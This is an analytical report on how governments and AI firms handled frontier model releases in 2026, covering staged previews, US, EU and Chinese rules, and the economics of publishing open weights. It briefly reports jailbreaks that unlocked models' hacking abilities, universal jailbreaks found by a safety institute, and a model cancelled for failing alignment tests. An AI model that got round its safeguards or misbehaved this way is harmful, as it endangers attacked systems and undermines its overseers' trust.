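Before that dispute was over, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The request had no legal force, but OpenAI agreed to it.

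The preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI gave officials the names of customers and the government responded. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that the company knew it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

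OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on Thursday 9 July, the date given in Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). Tarre reported the next day, in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (2026), that all three versions were available in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API. Most customers therefore waited 13 days longer than the approved ones.

The public evidence for the delay came from OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-5.6 fell below the company's Critical level for hacking. The government's reasons became public through an anonymous source, who told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

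Thirteen days is long enough to test a filter but gives defenders little time to repair software. Commey's formula for a useful head start shows how little. Suppose the approved companies need 4.8 months on average to protect their systems, and attackers need six months to get an equivalent model. The chance that the companies finish first, within the window, is:

| Length of the window | Chance of a useful head start |
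|---|---|
| 13 days | 8% |
| 30 days | 17% |
| 90 days | 37% |

These rates are only illustrations, and some of the companies may already have had similar tools. Still, the GPT-5.6 preview would be hard to justify mainly as a way to get patches out, and it makes more sense as extra time for testing.

### The security case and the objections

Officials became more worried after Anthropic warned in April that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that criminals could use. Sacks complained that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", but conceded some truth in the warning, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

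There is a reasonable argument for acting quickly on incomplete evidence. On 12 June officials couldn't be sure how much of Mythos 5's hacking ability the reported jailbreak had unlocked. If it had unlocked all of it, any Fable 5 user could have learned the method and attacked real systems. The government could reverse a pause in a few weeks, unlike a successful attack on a power company.

That argument justifies a short emergency pause better than a 19-day one. Anthropic found on the first day that other public models could discover the same vulnerabilities. It objected that the standard of recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to everyone. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the action had a factual basis.

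The government's treatment of GPT-5.6 makes its standard harder to understand. AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks for that model even as OpenAI fixed them, whereas nobody had reported one for Fable 5. GPT-5.6 still went on general sale after 13 days of restricted access. Officials may have seen other evidence, but without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government had a good reason to treat the two companies differently.

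Both companies accepted some government involvement. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules based on technical facts. OpenAI accepted the preview as a short-term step but objected to making it the default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders as well as ordinary customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

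Others worried more about how much discretion officials had. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, made a similar criticism. On its first day in office, the administration had cancelled a Biden-era requirement for companies to submit safety tests because it considered the rule too burdensome.

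### The confidential framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review. The White House went over the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August, according to Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026). The White House decided to keep the framework secret.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable but argues that secrecy makes the process arbitrary. A developer can't predict whether the NSA will count its model as covered, and has no published way to appeal. The order also leaves open when the 30 days begin and what happens if officials haven't finished by the end. De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release the model when the time runs out, unless the government names a legal power to stop it and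 explains why.

A government can set clear rules and still keep some information secret. De Mooy gives the example of export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered a restriction but kept its assessment methods classified. Publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review would carry less risk than publishing the exact hacking tests, which might help a developer train a model to do badly on them.

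De Mooy also mentions reports that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI has since published assessments of Chinese models such as GLM-5.2, so any such instruction can't have covered every assessment.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Companies that publish weights have a particular reason to want to see the rules, because they may have no limited-access stage during which a review could take place.

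### The September accord and its December deadlines

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

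The administration's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October. It told developers to report incidents, as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, recounts. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced that each company would do the following:

| By the end of | What each company promised |
|---|---|
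| December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check that the company is complying |

A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. The commitments also don't oblige a company to delay a release if the auditor finds a problem. The commitments could still be useful for models that a company uses only internally, which a review tied to release would miss.

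The US measures differed greatly in their legal force and in what they cost users:

| Measure | Who decided | Legal basis | Public evidence | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Trump; the NSA director picks the covered models | Binds agencies only | None, as the tests are classified | A possible wait before partners and the public get a model |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive, 12 June | Commerce Department | Export-control law | None from the government | 19 days without Fable 5 |
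| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | Two White House offices asked; OpenAI agreed | None | OpenAI's own tests | A 13-day wait for most customers |
| Accord, 29 September | Trump and six companies | None | No test results needed | No direct delay |

### State laws and the EU AI Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model, but the state doesn't have to approve the report. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law applies to downloadable models as well as hosted ones.

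New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Like California's law, it gives officials more information but doesn't let them choose the release date. Congress may still override some of these requirements, as the law firm Pillsbury mentions a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily block certain state AI laws.

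The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must also prepare technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. Those that release open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from these last two duties if they also publish information about the model's design and use.

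The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether the model is hosted or downloadable, and they can delay a release if the developer needs more time to meet them. The Commission doesn't approve models before release, but it can later require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one.

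Unlike the NSA's secret tests, a threshold based on computing power lets a developer work out before training whether the rules will apply. A federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. De Mooy points out that more efficient training can produce an equally dangerous model below the threshold, and that further training with fairly little computing power can add abilities without crossing it. De Mooy recommends using such a threshold only to decide which models need a closer look.

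### China's filing rules and draft export controls

China directly controls when some hosted services are released. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with regulators before offering a service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes public chatbots. Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to everyone until 31 August, after getting approval.

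The rules partly concern political content, requiring services to uphold "core socialist values", so passing the assessment doesn't show that a model is protected against misuse for hacking. They cover services for the public in mainland China, but not developers that only do research or serve only users abroad. The rules can therefore delay a chatbot's launch in China without delaying the publication of the same model's weights for the rest of the world.

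In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the controls would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas, but not to foreigners using it through a website, app or API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

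Under the draft, a Chinese company would need a licence to install an unpublished model in a data centre in Singapore if the model is on the list. It wouldn't need one to keep the model in China and serve customers in Singapore from there. If it had already published the weights, anyone in Singapore could install them. The draft could therefore make it harder to sell a model privately abroad than to publish it for free download, although much depends on how officials handle the simpler licences.

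Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). The proposal didn't stop developers from publishing leading Chinese models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days later.

| Rule | Effect on timing | Effect on openness | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
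| California's SB 53 | A report must be ready at launch | None | To the public and the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | No approval needed | None | To the public and the state |
| EU AI Act | No prior approval, but the Commission can require withdrawal | Fewer duties for open models without systemic risk | To regulators, other companies and the public |
| China's 2023 measures | Public chatbots need clearance before launch in China | None directly | To regulators |
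| China's draft export controls | Licensing could delay some exports | Limits private copies abroad; exempts published technology | To regulators |

### Weights published abroad

The June directive worked within hours because Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone. No such order could have stopped people from using GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers. The US government has no authority over most of those people, and the Chinese government couldn't find all the copies. The same is true of open-weight models published in California or Paris. The EU can tell a provider to recall its model, but once people have downloaded the weights, a recall can do little more than stop the provider from distributing more copies.

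Governments can still influence what people do with the copies. They can keep a model out of their own agencies, stop contractors from using it, or press hosting companies to take it down. They can also prosecute people who use it to commit crimes. In his June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise cases in which someone uses AI to break into a computer. These powers work better on organisations that have something to lose than on anonymous attackers in other countries.

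Sudden withdrawals of hosted models may also encourage foreign customers to switch to open ones. A German bank using Fable 5 in June lost it without notice because of an American decision that singled out foreigners. If the bank had run a downloaded model on its own servers, the American government could not have turned it off. De Mooy notes that universities, health systems and banks now depend on suppliers that a government can switch off without published criteria. A bank worried about this could be better off with a slightly weaker model that it controls.

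That concern is plausible, but nobody has published figures on how many customers switched because of the June order. Customers had easier options, since Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were still available. A 19-day interruption may also matter less to them than price.

American companies have been adopting Chinese open models, which the June order was not aimed at. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the trend. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) explains that companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Adopters include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

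The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended banning them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. A ban would reduce the government's exposure, but it would leave the weights available to everyone else. Better American models might persuade companies to switch without a ban, though the US government could not recall the weights of either the American or the Chinese models.

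## How firms' release practices compare

Governments have fixed the timing of only a few releases, so most differences between firms come from their own decisions. The table covers a recent leading model from each of ten developers, plus a second from Google. "General access" means any ordinary customer can use the model, even if they have to pay. A question mark means the entry is unconfirmed, not that the firm has published nothing.

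| Firm | Model and first release | First outside users | Days until general access | Weights | Safety document at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | Paying customers | 0 | Not published | System card |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | Early testers, then paying customers | 0 from launch | Not published | System card |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon, 28 October 2026 | Selected cyber defenders | 13 | Not published | ? |
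| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November 2026 | Paying customers | 0 | Not published | ? |
| xAI | Grok 4.8, still unreleased on 10 November 2026 | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Meta | Llama 3.1, 23 July 2024 | Anyone | 0 | Same day | ? |
| Amazon | Ergo, 1 December 2026 | Anyone | 0 | Same day | ? |
| Mistral | Large 4, weights in late October 2026 | ? | ? | Published, wait unconfirmed | ? |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, by April 2026 | ? | ? | Published, wait unconfirmed | ? |
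| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 23 October 2026 | Anyone, through Moonshot's service | 0 | After 12 days | ? |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max, mid-November 2026 | ? | ? | Not published | ? |

Meta's row is over two years old, and Meta has released newer models since, so the row is weak evidence of what the company does now. xAI's row is nearly empty because Elon Musk was still describing Grok 4.8 as an upcoming model on 10 November, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (November 2026). xAI's older record is clearer. The company hosts its new models and has sometimes published the weights much later. It published Grok-1's weights in March 2024, over four months after launch, and Grok 2's in August 2025, about a year after launch. By then a model is usually well behind the best open ones, so publishing it adds little risk and the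 firm loses little.

Only two firms' safety documents can be compared. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on launch day and included a section on its internal use of the models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also refers to an accompanying system card. This is an improvement on April 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

A model with a zero in the table may still have had an earlier release stage. Some reviewers had GPT-6.2 before its launch and complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops or stopped before finishing a task. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI thinks some of them used a version without last-minute improvements. If so, customers received a slightly different model from the one those reviewers tried. That is harmless when the change fixes a bug, but a safety test on the earlier version might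 need repeating.

"General access" can also be limited to subscribers. When Google opened Carbon to consumers, it required an Ultra subscription, which starts at $100 a month in the United States.

### Which models the leading US firms stage

In autumn 2026 Google released models very quickly but still released one of them in stages. It introduced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October but let only selected cybersecurity experts use it (Park, 2026, *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Tops Benchmarks, But You Can't Use It*). *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November.

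Neon followed eight days later without such a preview. It went straight to subscribers on the Pro and Ultra plans, according to Levytam's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis* (2026). Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, reports in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. The company gave Neon 61 points on its general index and Carbon 60.

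General ability therefore doesn't explain why Google treated Carbon and Neon differently, but hacking ability might. Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) advertises Carbon's "frontier performance in cybersecurity", and AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026) mentions a more restricted route to Neon's cyber version. The order of release could also explain the difference. Customers already had Carbon when Neon arrived, so holding back Neon, which was about as strong, would have protected very little.

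Looking at Anthropic and OpenAI as well helps to separate these explanations.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Who got it first | Wait for general access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Project Glasswing members | 63 days, for a model of the same class |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | About 20 approved companies | 13 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Everyone | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | A limited set of organisations | Some days, exact number unconfirmed |
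| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | Selected cyber defenders | 13 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Everyone | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Everyone | None |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | Everyone | None |

All four staged models had unusual hacking ability, so these firms now seem to reserve staging mostly for models they or the government consider dangerous. But they also release some dangerous models without staging. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its most capable model for hacking, 22 points above GPT-6 Astra on one internal test. OpenAI rated it Critical for hacking, and it was the first model the company had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. It still reached ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API on the same day.

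GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model for everyday work, is also rated Critical for hacking. Once a firm's ordinary product has that rating, the firm can't use the rating to decide which models need a limited release first, unless it is willing to release nearly every model that way.

The eight releases better fit the rule that each firm stages the release of its first model at a new level of hacking ability, then opens the successors immediately. With only eight cases, it is easy to find a rule that fits them afterwards. The government also asked for the GPT-5.6 preview, so OpenAI might not have chosen it. Still, the rule makes some sense, because a firm learns most about its safeguards from the first such model, and attackers may have found ways to use that model by the time the second arrives.

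The firms continue to restrict the most dangerous uses of each model. Anthropic does this with its Fable and Mythos tiers, and invites organisations doing security or biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model would help with code review and patching at launch but refuse to write proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI planned to relax this restriction for defenders in the following weeks through Daybreak, its cyber defence programme.

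GPT-6 Astra's early users got access a few days before the public, but their version refused some of the work defenders need to do. The more useful privileges were due after general release. Such privileges can give defenders a head start of months while the public uses the ordinary model, provided its safeguards hold. Without safeguards, Astra solved all of ExploitBench's tasks, and during one test it found and used two zero-days.

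Carbon's 13 days, like GPT-5.6's, were too short to help much with patching, though Google may have learned useful things about its safeguards.

OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests, as Rojas recounts. Releasing it to vetted partners first would have been a poor remedy, since vetting protects against people who would misuse a model and does much less when the model itself misbehaves. Customers waited 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and its first upgrade.

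### Do Chinese firms host first and publish later?

Moonshot does, with waits of 11 days for Kimi K3's weights and 12 for Kimi K3.1 Pro's.

Other Chinese developers vary in how they release models. DeepSeek published R1's weights at once. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, starting with vetted security partners. This was much closer to Google's handling of Carbon than to Moonshot's practice, except that Z.ai then let everyone download the model. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights, as Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026) reported.

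A short hosted period can have commercial uses as well as safety ones. For those 12 days, only Moonshot could sell access to its new model. Afterwards, any cloud company with enough chips could compete with it. Moonshot could also use the time to fix faults in the software that runs the model before thousands of other people tried to install it.

### "Open China, closed America"

The table has exceptions to the common description of American firms as closed and Chinese firms as open. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI are American and have published weights, though OpenAI kept its best models hosted when it released its gpt-oss models under a permissive licence in August 2025. Alibaba, which is Chinese, keeps its flagship closed but has published many smaller Qwen models. Baidu, also Chinese, launched Ernie Bot as a hosted service in 2023. Mistral, which is French, released the weights of a trillion-parameter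 model in October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (October 2026).

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all keep their strongest models closed, and the best downloadable model in early December was Chinese. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was well ahead of Amazon's Ergo. Someone who wants the most capable model they can run themselves will therefore probably choose a Chinese one, even though American alternatives exist.

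Nationality is also hard to separate from a firm's competitive position. The three American firms that publish least also have the strongest public models. Amazon, which publishes, is behind them, as are Moonshot and Mistral. Comparing firms at one moment can't show whether Moonshot publishes because it is Chinese or because it is behind. Answering that requires evidence of how firms behave as their position changes.

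### Speed and openness vary separately

The table below sorts releases by timing and openness, and shows that the two are only weakly related. It measures timing as the wait for general access for hosted models, and as the wait for the weights to be released for the rest.

| Wait after announcement or first release | Hosted only | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon | Ergo, gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1 |
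| 11 to 14 days | GPT-5.6, Gemini 4 Carbon | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 |
| Several months or more | Ernie Bot | GPT-2, Grok 2 |

The table includes examples of every combination, but the number in each box doesn't show how common that combination is. GPT-6.2 Astra's release was fast and closed because anyone willing to pay could use it immediately, and OpenAI can still withdraw it. GPT-2's release was slow and open. Kimi K3 would move to the top row if the table counted hosted access, which Moonshot opened on the first day.

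### Why the practices differ

How a firm earns money explains some of the pattern. Commey reasons that a company selling hosted access profits from controlling that access, while a company with a wider platform can gain if its model becomes a standard. This fits OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, and Meta's older releases. Meta reported that developers could run the largest Llama 3.1 model on their own infrastructure at roughly half the cost of GPT-4o, and acknowledged that wide adoption would benefit Meta too.

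The explanation is weaker for firms with large cloud businesses, because a cloud provider can profit from open or closed models. Amazon published Ergo, while Google and Alibaba kept their flagships closed. Moonshot sells hosted access and also gives the weights away. Giving them away may lose it less revenue than it seems to, since most customers lack the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3 and must pay someone to host it, and some will pay Moonshot.

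A shortage of computing capacity might push Chinese firms in particular towards publishing their models, because a company that can't get enough chips to serve the whole world can let foreign cloud companies host them. US export controls make this plausible. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing sales to China of chips up to the H200's class case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. But guidance in May kept a licence requirement for covered advanced-chip exports involving Chinese-headquartered companies, wherever they operate.

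The evidence for this motive is circumstantial. Moonshot had enough capacity to open Kimi K3 to its users from the first day, and Amazon published a model despite owning one of the world's largest clouds. A shortage of capacity also does not seem to explain Google's limited preview of Carbon well. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the API price would double on 1 December, and a firm badly short of chips would be unlikely to start at half price. Google did, however, set daily limits on Carbon's use in Search.

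Foreign customers may also distrust a service hosted in China, and published weights let them run the model elsewhere. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July intrusion shows that this benefit is real, but not that Z.ai published the model to win such customers. Easy customisation is the only attraction the House committee chairs listed for American adopters that clearly favours having the weights. Qwen4-Max's sales outside China would be a better test of how much distrust matters.

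National policy doesn't fully explain the differences between US and Chinese firms, because both governments encourage open models. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models and wider access to computing power. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, from the same year, calls for cross-border open-source communities and help for developing countries. Commey treats DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 as industrial examples of the Chinese policy, but R1 came out in January 2025, six months before that plan, so the plan can't have caused its release. China's filing rules may still make it easier to publish a model than to launch a public chatbot at home.

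There is better evidence for competition, at least as a reason for speed. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in early September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google opened Carbon on the 10th, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on the 17th and Google released Neon on the 18th. Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices also moved together. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic cut its prices to $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2, and eight days later OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.2 Astra.

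Matching prices are strong evidence that the firms watch each other. Matching release dates are weaker evidence, since firms that each release something every few weeks will often do so at the same time by chance. Competition did not stop OpenAI from cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, even though Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) had already described the company as falling behind its rivals' pace.

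Competition can also encourage openness. Amazon pitched its open-weight model Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much. A firm with the second- or third-best model may find it easier to compete on price and control than on ability.

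Beliefs about risk are the hardest cause to measure, because a firm can cite safety for a decision it wanted to make anyway. Anthropic's policy ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI told the US Senate in 2023 that the most capable models should need licensing or registration. Those statements are consistent with keeping weights private, but each company's revenue also gives it a reason to do so. Decisions that go against a firm's commercial interests are stronger evidence of its beliefs. OpenAI gave up a planned release in October, and its stricter limits on GPT-6.2 may block some legitimate security work, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports.

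Filtering Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data was also costly, so Moonshot evidently took misuse seriously, yet it published the weights anyway. Moonshot and the closed American firms may therefore disagree less about whether such models are dangerous than about whether keeping the weights private would prevent enough harm to justify the drawbacks.

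## Whether firms stay open once they lead

The three American firms with the strongest public models keep their flagships' weights private, while several of the firms behind them publish theirs. One hypothesis is that a firm publishes weights while it is behind to win users, attract researchers and influence what other people build, then stops once it is ahead because it has more to lose. If that is right, Moonshot and other open developers will close their models if they overtake the leaders, and people who rely on strong open models will have fewer to choose from.

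### When publishing pays

A firm that cared only about money would publish a model's weights if:

adoption gain > (monthly hosted profit lost × months of lead) + expected misuse and legal costs

The adoption gain is what the firm expects to earn from wider use of its model. The lead is the time until customers can get an equally good model elsewhere. After that, the firm can't charge much extra for access even if it has kept the weights private.

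Suppose a firm would gain $150 million from wider adoption if it published its model, but would lose $50 million in hosted profit for each month of its lead, and has no other costs. With a one-month lead, it would lose $50 million, so it publishes. With a six-month lead, it would lose $300 million, so it stays closed. Its choice changes at three months, where the loss equals the gain. The table shows the effect of changing one of these invented figures at a time.

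| Case | Adoption gain | Hosted profit lost per month | Misuse and legal costs | Longest lead at which publishing still pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $150m | $50m | None | 3 months |
| Riskier model | $150m | $50m | $50m | 2 months |
| Small hosted business | $150m | $10m | None | 15 months |
| Firm that counts only near-term gains | $60m | $50m | None | 1.2 months |

A firm with a small hosted business can stay open despite a long lead, while one with a large hosted business may close when it is barely ahead. The rule also suggests that a leader might publish a model once its lead has gone. xAI's release of Grok 2's weights about a year after the model's launch fits this.

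The adoption gain is hard to measure. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compares language-model researchers with other programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. After Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, the researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the other group, depending on the method. Some of that rise may have had other causes, since GPT-4 came out less than three weeks later and the field was already growing fast. Alibaba's Qwen models have also attracted outside work, with more than 150,000 published derivatives by August 2026, according to a count cited in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

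Most of the gain from openness seems to come later. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. In the paper's economic model, firms publish their AI models anyway because they learn from what outside developers do with one and use it to improve the next. The estimate assumes that firms weigh these costs and benefits correctly, so it can't show whether openness is a good investment or a mistake. But if it is roughly right, a firm whose investors want profits soon may stop releasing its models openly even if its lead hasn't changed.

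Law can also change a firm's incentive to stay open. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes a developer that can avoid some legal duties by being open enough, but gives up revenue to do so. The EU's exemptions for open models work somewhat like this, but they don't cover models that pose systemic risk. Developers of the strongest models therefore get the least legal benefit from openness, which makes it harder to tell whether a leading firm closes its models because of the law or because of its lead.

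### Why a leader might close

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a project could start open and close at the right moment. Most leading AI developers still published much of their research at the time. Early openness helps with recruitment because researchers like to publish and build reputations. It may also reveal little that would have stayed secret, since the information would probably have spread before the most critical stage anyway.

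An openness policy that a project can reverse isn't a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom was writing mainly about code and research, but the same applies to weights, since a firm that has published one model can still withhold the next.

Bostrom also gave a reason for closing unrelated to profit. If every developer has the same methods, the race is tighter, and a leader can't pause for safety work without losing its place. A firm that closes once it leads may therefore be protecting its revenue, its ability to slow down, or both, and outsiders couldn't tell which from the decision alone.

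A follower can also publish a model to force down the price of a rival's product, which is one of the commercial motives Commey lists. If customers can run a free model that is almost as good, the leader has to cut its prices, while the follower has little revenue to lose. This no longer makes sense if the follower takes the lead, because it would be forcing down the price of its own product.

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models the race as a game. Each lab has a position, measured in scientific progress, and wants to be as far ahead of its best rival as possible. Publishing improves a lab's position by bringing in fixes, ideas and recruits from outside, but it also helps rivals. A lab publishes only if its gain is at least as large as the rise in the best rival's position.

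Suppose three labs' positions are scored 100, 90 and 60, and publishing adds 5 to a lab's own score. If the last lab publishes, its stronger rivals learn little and gain 1 each. The last lab is then 36 behind the leader instead of 40, so it benefits from publishing. If the leader publishes, the second lab learns a lot and gains 8. The leader's advantage would fall from 10 to 7, so it doesn't publish.

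In this example, the leader stays closed because the second lab gains 8 from the release and the leader gains only 5, not because of the size of the lead. If the second lab gained 3, the leader would publish. The example therefore supports the hypothesis less than it seems to. Mladenovic and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that leaders learn little from weaker labs, which gives the weaker labs a reason to publish. That is plausible, but they offer no data on how much any lab learns from another's release.

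Xu and colleagues find that a market leader's best level of openness can fall and then rise. In their economic model, a company builds an application on the leader's AI model, knowing that a rival AI model is coming. The more the company learns about the leader's AI model, the more it would lose by switching.

- If this learning is weak, the leader opens fully and charges a high fee until the company leaves.
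- If it is stronger, the leader restricts openness so that the company can't easily carry its work over to the rival.
- If it is very strong, the leader cuts its fee and opens up somewhat, because the company's experience is enough to keep it.

"Openness" here includes documentation and tools as well as weights, so the result can't be used to predict directly when a firm will publish a model. But it suggests that openness is less risky for a leader with loyal customers than the simple rule implies.

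### A test on 86 models

Habibi also tested the hypothesis more directly, using 86 language models with scores on MMLU, a broad exam marked out of 100. Habibi calculated each model's lead over the best open model available at the time. For each extra 10 points of lead, the chance that the developer would publish was 10 to 11 percentage points lower. Once Habibi allowed for the lead, the model's score made almost no difference to that chance.

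That is about what the hypothesis predicts, but the comparison is mostly between firms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google built most of the best closed models, and the first two rarely published anything. The regression doesn't track individual firms as their positions change, so it can't rule out that firms inclined to secrecy happened to be good at building models. The data are also old, since the study came out in January 2025, just as DeepSeek published R1.

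Other things being equal, models from Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to be open than those from other for-profit developers, which is evidence against a simple link between size and secrecy. Habibi explains this with a theory in which openness most attracts firms that own many, but not most, of the products that could use the model. A small firm needs to sell access now, and a firm that owned nearly all the products would gain little from outsiders' help.

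### Two kinds of lead

The history of individual firms is a better test, but "leading" can mean being ahead of other open models or ahead of all other models, so the table separates the two.

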